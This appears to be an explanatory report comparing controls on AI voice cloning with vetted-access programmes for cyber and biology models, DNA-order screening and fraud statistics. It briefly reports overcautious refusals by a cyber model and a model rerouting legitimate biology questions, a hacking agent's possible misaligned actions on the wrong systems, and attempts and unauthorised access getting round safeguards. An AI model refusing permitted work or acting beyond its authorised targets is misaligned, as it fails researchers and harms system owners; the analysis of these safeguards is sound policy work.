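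Only a small share of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI is clearly connected with the cloning of relatives' voices. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a family member in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the $893 million total. Investment scams account for $632 million, with scammers using AI to write thousands of personalised messages or fake celebrity endorsements. Businesses lost $30 million to fraudulent payment requests involving AI, in 135 complaints averaging roughly $224,000 each. The FBI says scammers can make these requests with cloned voices or AI-written emails, but it doesn't separate the two.

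All these figures depend on victims' reports, which rarely confirm that a voice was cloned. The figures also don't identify the cloning tool, so they can't show whether the scammer used an open model, a service with weak checks or a service with strong checks.

### Are controls pointless once open models exist?

There is a strong argument that access controls do little to stop determined offenders once a model can be downloaded. Developers cannot recall published files, the downloaded models are nearly as good as commercial products, and offenders can share the work of setting them up. Meanwhile, the controls inconvenience honest customers, including patients who can't pass a speaker check. On this view, the controls move fraud from one tool to another without reducing it.

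The opposing argument is that most misuse is opportunistic and involves whichever tool is easiest to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing models from hosting sites creates "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". A teenager who wants to embarrass a teacher may give up if a website requires the teacher to consent by reading a sentence aloud.

Controls probably prevent a fair share of pranks and impulsive harassment but very little organised investment fraud, so both sides can be right about different offenders. Controls would be pointless only if almost nobody gave up when blocked, which the experience with Grok makes unlikely. But even a large number of blocked pranks would not show that controls had greatly reduced financial losses.

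People who focus on open models can also miss an easier substitute. A customer whom one company refuses may be able to use another website that clones a voice for anyone who ticks a box. A rule that applied to every hosted service would remove that option, leaving only the harder one of downloading a model. If this raised the share who give up from 20% to 60%, again an invented figure, the harm prevented in the first row of the table would rise from 11% to 32%. Open models would limit what the rule could achieve, but they wouldn't make it useless.

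Sites that host software can also make misuse slightly harder. GitHub said in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) that it would distinguish harmful misuse from "legitimate dual or general use". Under such a policy, a site can remove a project built for abuse but would normally leave up a general speech model, since audiobook makers and fraudsters use the same files.

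Restricting the publication of the models themselves would go further, and it is much more contentious. In the wider debate over open models, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes it, critics worry about the loss of safeguards and about flaws that developers can't repair in copies already downloaded. Supporters value open models as a check on large technology companies. For voice cloning, a restriction would come late, because people already have the current models. The VoxCPM team says future versions will include watermarking and detection of cloned voices, but anyone who doesn't want these features can keep using the current version.

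### Defences that don't depend on the provider

The simplest protection against a cloned voice is to stop treating the voice as proof of identity. The FTC (2026) tells people who receive suspicious toll demands to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real. Similarly, someone who gets a suspicious call from a relative can hang up and call back using the number in their own contacts. This works regardless of how good the clone is or which tool produced it, and it works equally well against a human mimic.

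Scammers can get around a call-back. They may say the grandson's phone is broken, or keep the victim on the line and insist on secrecy. They can also persuade a phone company to transfer the relative's number to them (a SIM swap), although the FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025. In case a relative can't be reached, a family can agree in advance on a secret word or a second person to call. A company can be stricter and require staff to confirm any large payment through a number already on file, whoever seems to be asking, which would also cover requests made in a video meeting with fake colleagues.

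Caller authentication verifies the phone number, not the voice. US carriers use STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the company that originates a call attaches a digital signature that indicates how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the number. This makes it harder to display a false number, but only if that company checks the caller's right to it. Lingo Telecom gave the highest level of assurance to the Biden robocalls, which displayed a false number. A valid signature doesn't identify the speaker, so a scammer who uses a cloned voice on a legitimately obtained number can pass.

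Software that detects synthetic speech is less dependable than either of these methods. Baroudi and colleagues tested an unadapted standard detector trained on 2019 data. In one test with Qwen3-TTS, it caught 1 clone in 100 and wrongly flagged 17% of genuine recordings. On air-traffic radio, it flagged 99% of genuine speech. Phone calls also degrade sound, although the researchers didn't test them. Müller and Choong built a newer detector that did much better, with 94.5% accuracy overall, but its accuracy fell to 83.7% on the type of model that dominates open-source releases.

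Telling people to be suspicious also has a downside. Müller and Choong's players recognised fakes about as well as participants in a similar 2021 study, but they mistook about 36% of genuine clips for fakes, up from 27%. Someone who distrusts every distressing call may abandon a relative who really is in trouble. Calling back helps in that case too, because it can confirm that the call was genuine.

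These habits protect only people who have a chance to check before they act. A voter who hears a fake recording of a candidate can't call the candidate back. Checking also doesn't prevent harms that don't rely on deception, such as fake sexual images and narrators losing work. Preventing those harms still depends on how hard it is to copy a person's voice or face.

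## Restricted access to AI for cybersecurity and biology: do the lessons carry over?

AI companies say they let defenders use their strongest hacking models first mainly because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the fix, whatever tool an attacker has. By contrast, calling a relative back protects one person from one fake call. OpenAI launched a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April. These programmes give vetted users capabilities that the companies withhold from the public. Both companies have also restricted capabilities in biology, where a single failure could do far more damage.

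### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in "my code", an example given in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Software that screens for dangerous requests will therefore block some honest work. On 5 February, OpenAI launched the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which relaxes the screening for users who identify themselves as defenders.

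Individuals submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona checks, according to Willison (2026). Organisations describe themselves and their planned work. Under OpenAI's published contract for business customers, a false answer is a breach, and only the customer's own staff may use the access, for approved defensive purposes. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI still depends heavily on what applicants say about their plans, but they have more to lose by lying than someone who ticks a box at a voice-cloning service.

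In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly vetted users a model trained to refuse less, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). By May the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) recommends the middle level for most defenders, who need to review code, analyse malware and check fixes. The highest level was for critical-infrastructure defenders doing work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

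OpenAI has since measured what vetting unlocks. In August it renamed the two vetted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
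| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the screening software, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests, so the vetting for Red matters most. The figure for GPT-5.5-Cyber also shows that passing the vetting didn't guarantee a useful tool, and security researchers had complained about that model's persistent refusals.

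OpenAI monitors vetted users and may limit their access to services that keep no record of requests. Since September it has required individuals in Daybreak to log in with hardware security keys, because a criminal who stole an account would get the access that vetting is meant to restrict. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* points out that the monitoring also creates a risk, because anyone who stole OpenAI's logs could learn about flaws its customers hadn't yet repaired.

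Besides vetting users, OpenAI has delayed a model that reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests. It postponed the model, Astra, days before the August announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began by giving access to a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Maintainers of open-source software could apply,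 but the announcement gave no criteria for anyone else.

Some independent observers supported the restriction, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, all of which had to meet the company's security requirements. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people an attack could affect is a better reason for choosing a customer than an existing relationship with an account team, which Microsoft requires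 for custom voices.

The general restriction ended a week later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave its existing partners Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class and still did not have access to its hacking skills.

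Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the release to better safeguards. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around them without finding one, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. But a week before the release, Anthropic had said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. The safeguards may have been almost finished by then. Outsiders can't tell how much commercial pressure affected the timing.

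Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic knew which organisations its partners were, but not the citizenship of every employee. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration that followed. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

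In August Anthropic also gave business customers some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without direct access to it. They could have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who can't instruct the model can't easily steer it towards an attack. OpenAI's preset voices limited customers in a similar way, but many defenders lose little from Anthropic's limit because they wanted a list of repairs anyway.

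Individuals could apply for Mythos itself from 6 October, six months after the first announcement. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Verified identity and a description of the work | Two days |
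| Red Team Access | Penetration testing and developing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of expertise, such as certifications or an industry accreditation | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government | None |

Applicants for the upper tiers must also declare that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic keeps usage records by default to look for abuse, though some customers are exempt. It moved the Glasswing partners into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the newest version is still available only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, so the restriction on hacking skills has loosened but not ended.

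Unauthorised users also gained access to Mythos, according to a news summary linked from FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*. Neither company's programme documents give the number of applicants refused or the number of approved users later caught misusing a model. The same figures are missing for Microsoft's custom voices.

### Vetted access for biology

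OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved the model for organisations working to improve human health, doing legitimate research, and maintaining strong security and governance. Access is limited to approved users, and buying a subscription isn't enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

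A separate programme relaxes the restrictions on OpenAI's general models for vetted organisations, which have to describe themselves and their proposed uses (OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety controls, so its checks cover the laboratory as well as the user. When a member of the public uploads a recording to a voice-cloning company, there is no equivalent institution whose controls the company can check.

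Anthropic's approach was less selective at first, and Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Anthropic had found that Mythos-class models could predict better than specialised software how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapies, which use such viruses to deliver treatment, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers access to a version without the biology restrictions, and it now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program.

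Biological design tools are specialised models, often from university laboratories, that propose new proteins or other biological sequences. Under managed access, the developer would host a risky tool and vet its users instead of publishing the files. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security nonprofit, discussed this option in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), alongside safeguards built into the tools. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI. Such controls could keep a dangerous capability out of open-weight models. It is far too late to restrict training data for voice synthesis in this way, since anyone can collect recordings of speech.

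### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the request. Several of the largest agreed on a common procedure in 2009, when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The supplier verifies the customer's identity, and software compares each ordered sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff review the order and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

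Researchers have found serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A 2025 study in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, showed that screening software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned, though updated software caught about 97% of those most likely to work.

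The two results look contradictory because the researchers tested different things. Microsoft's team tested software on a set of sequences, while Esvelt's group tested whether real companies would fill an order. A supplier with good software may still ship the order because an employee accepts the customer's explanation, and another supplier may not screen at all. Consumer Reports found a similar gap in voice cloning, where most of the services it tried didn't use the available speaker checks.

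### Five differences between the cases

| | Voices and faces | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an identifiable person consent? | Yes, the person copied | Often, the system's owner | No |
| Does a harmful request look different? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| How bad could one failure be? | Usually one victim or company, occasionally an election | Millions of people | A pandemic |
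| How soon does a substitute appear? | Already available | About a month for a near-equal rival, but with restrictions of its own | Many design tools are already public |
| Do defenders gain from early access? | A little | Yes, if they make repairs in time | Possibly, but more slowly |

The owner of a computer system can agree to an attack on it, much as a speaker can agree to have their voice cloned. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system has approved each test in advance, but this still relies on the applicant's word. Voice companies have gone further by having the speaker read a new sentence, and a hacking tool could require comparable evidence. For example, before the tool attacked a website, the user could have to publish a random code there, as website owners already do to get security certificates. This check would exclude strangers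 but not someone who had already broken in, and it wouldn't work for software that anyone can download and study on their own computer. In biology, nobody could give equivalent consent, because a pathogen could harm anyone.

Screening requests helps most with DNA, because an order may match a known pathogen. The purpose of a line of code or a spoken sentence is seldom as clear, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on vetting people.

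Substitutes for Mythos Preview appeared quickly, but they weren't freely available. By 7 May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI restricted those skills too, so someone Anthropic had refused couldn't simply sign up with OpenAI instead. By contrast, when OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning to the public. In the harm-prevented formula, more blocked users give up as long as every company with a comparable model restricts it. Anthropic didn't expect this to last, and in June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

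The value of the delay depends on how much defenders repair in that time. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations which warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but these must also be repaired. At a hypothetical rate of 200 a week, the partners would fix about half of them in six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that its researchers working on open-source software had identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. Some of the other issues may be harmless or false alarms, so the share of real flaws repaired could be higher than these figures suggest.

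Even so, 458 accepted patches are a more tangible result than anything Voice Engine's delay produced. OpenAI asked banks to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but it couldn't fix their login systems itself, and many banks had little reason to hurry. In biology, early access could help researchers prepare vaccines and tests. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes OpenAI's sponsorship of such work. But a vaccine needs trials and factories, so a few months' head start provides less protection than it does in software.

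### When a small error rate is too high

PatientDesk's speaker check accepted 0.45% of impostors. If 1,000 impostors tried to clone voices, and each one who passed caused $10,000 of harm, the expected loss would be $45,000. If only 10 people tried to get a biology model in order to make a pathogen, the vetting had the same error rate, and each success caused $10 billion of harm, the expected loss would be $450 million, 10,000 times as much from a hundredth as many attempts.

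This overstates the danger in one respect, because a person with access to the model would still need skill, materials and a laboratory. The error rate is also misleading because it comes from comparing voice recordings. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how often a trusted-access programme admits the wrong person.

Access can also be misused after an organisation has been properly vetted. Suppose 200 organisations each give 25 employees access, and in any year one employee in 10,000 abuses it or loses control of an account. The chance of at least one such incident a year would be about 39%. A voice company could accept that risk, but for the most dangerous capabilities it is a good reason to limit the number of users, monitor what they do and require hardware keys.

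OpenAI acknowledges that, besides being misused, a model with fewer safeguards can cause harm through its own misaligned behaviour. Voice companies don't face this risk because their cloning tools only produce recordings, whereas a hacking agent takes a series of actions on real computers. Vetting the user doesn't stop an agent from attacking the wrong system, so OpenAI tells customers to isolate the agent from the internet and from sensitive systems.

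Vetting is also more practical for biology than for voice synthesis, because a company with fewer applicants can examine each one more carefully. If each review took two hours, two or three full-time employees could vet 2,000 biology laboratories in a year, while a voice service with a million customers would need almost 1,200. Laboratories also have addresses, publication records and safety officers whom a reviewer can phone, whereas a person who wants to clone a voice for an audiobook may have only a passport to show.

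Cybersecurity falls between the two. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced tools. At two hours each, 300,000 reviews would keep about 350 people busy for a year. OpenAI wants to automate more of its vetting, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days. As these programmes grow, their checks may resemble those of a voice company, with an identity document, a stated purpose and some monitoring afterwards. Such checks may be adequate for malware analysis, but they would be a poor way to decide who gets help designing biological viruses.

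### Fairness, power and slower research

Restricted access tends to favour organisations that are already strong. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's richest companies, while independent researchers waited until October for Mythos. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reports that OpenAI initially offered the model only to US enterprise customers. This excluded a university in Kenya or a start-up in Denmark, regardless of its safety record.

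A hospital that never uses Mythos still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. That is a fair reason to start with companies whose software everyone uses, but Microsoft's repairs don't help the hospital find flaws in systems built specially for it. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic lets small testing firms without an accreditation qualify for Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and can document recent work, so a skilled tester who works alone still can't qualify.

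Critics also worry about who makes these decisions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, so AI companies help decide which security firms succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own security products, which gives them a commercial interest in who gets access. OpenAI's answer is to use clear, objective criteria, and it says it does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet both companies keep the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion.

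An independent body could be fairer. Anthropic has suggested one as a possible long-term home for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing, and the 2021 Stanford report proposed a neutral board for early access to AI models in general. Letting a government decide wouldn't necessarily make access more dependable. In June, one US government order led Anthropic to cut off access for defenders around the world for almost three weeks.

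The harm to research is clearest in biology. Fable's rerouting of questions prompted an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that biologists and chemists would be limited to the weaker class of model for now. OpenAI also concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

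Anthropic argues that an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal, and that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered the switch. That average covers all customers, most of whom never ask about biology. If 2% of sessions came from biologists and all of them triggered the switch, the overall rate could still be well under 5%, yet those scientists would have gained almost nothing from the new model. Voice companies' error rates can hide the same problem, since a check that rejects 0.5% of all speakers may reject most speakers with ALS.
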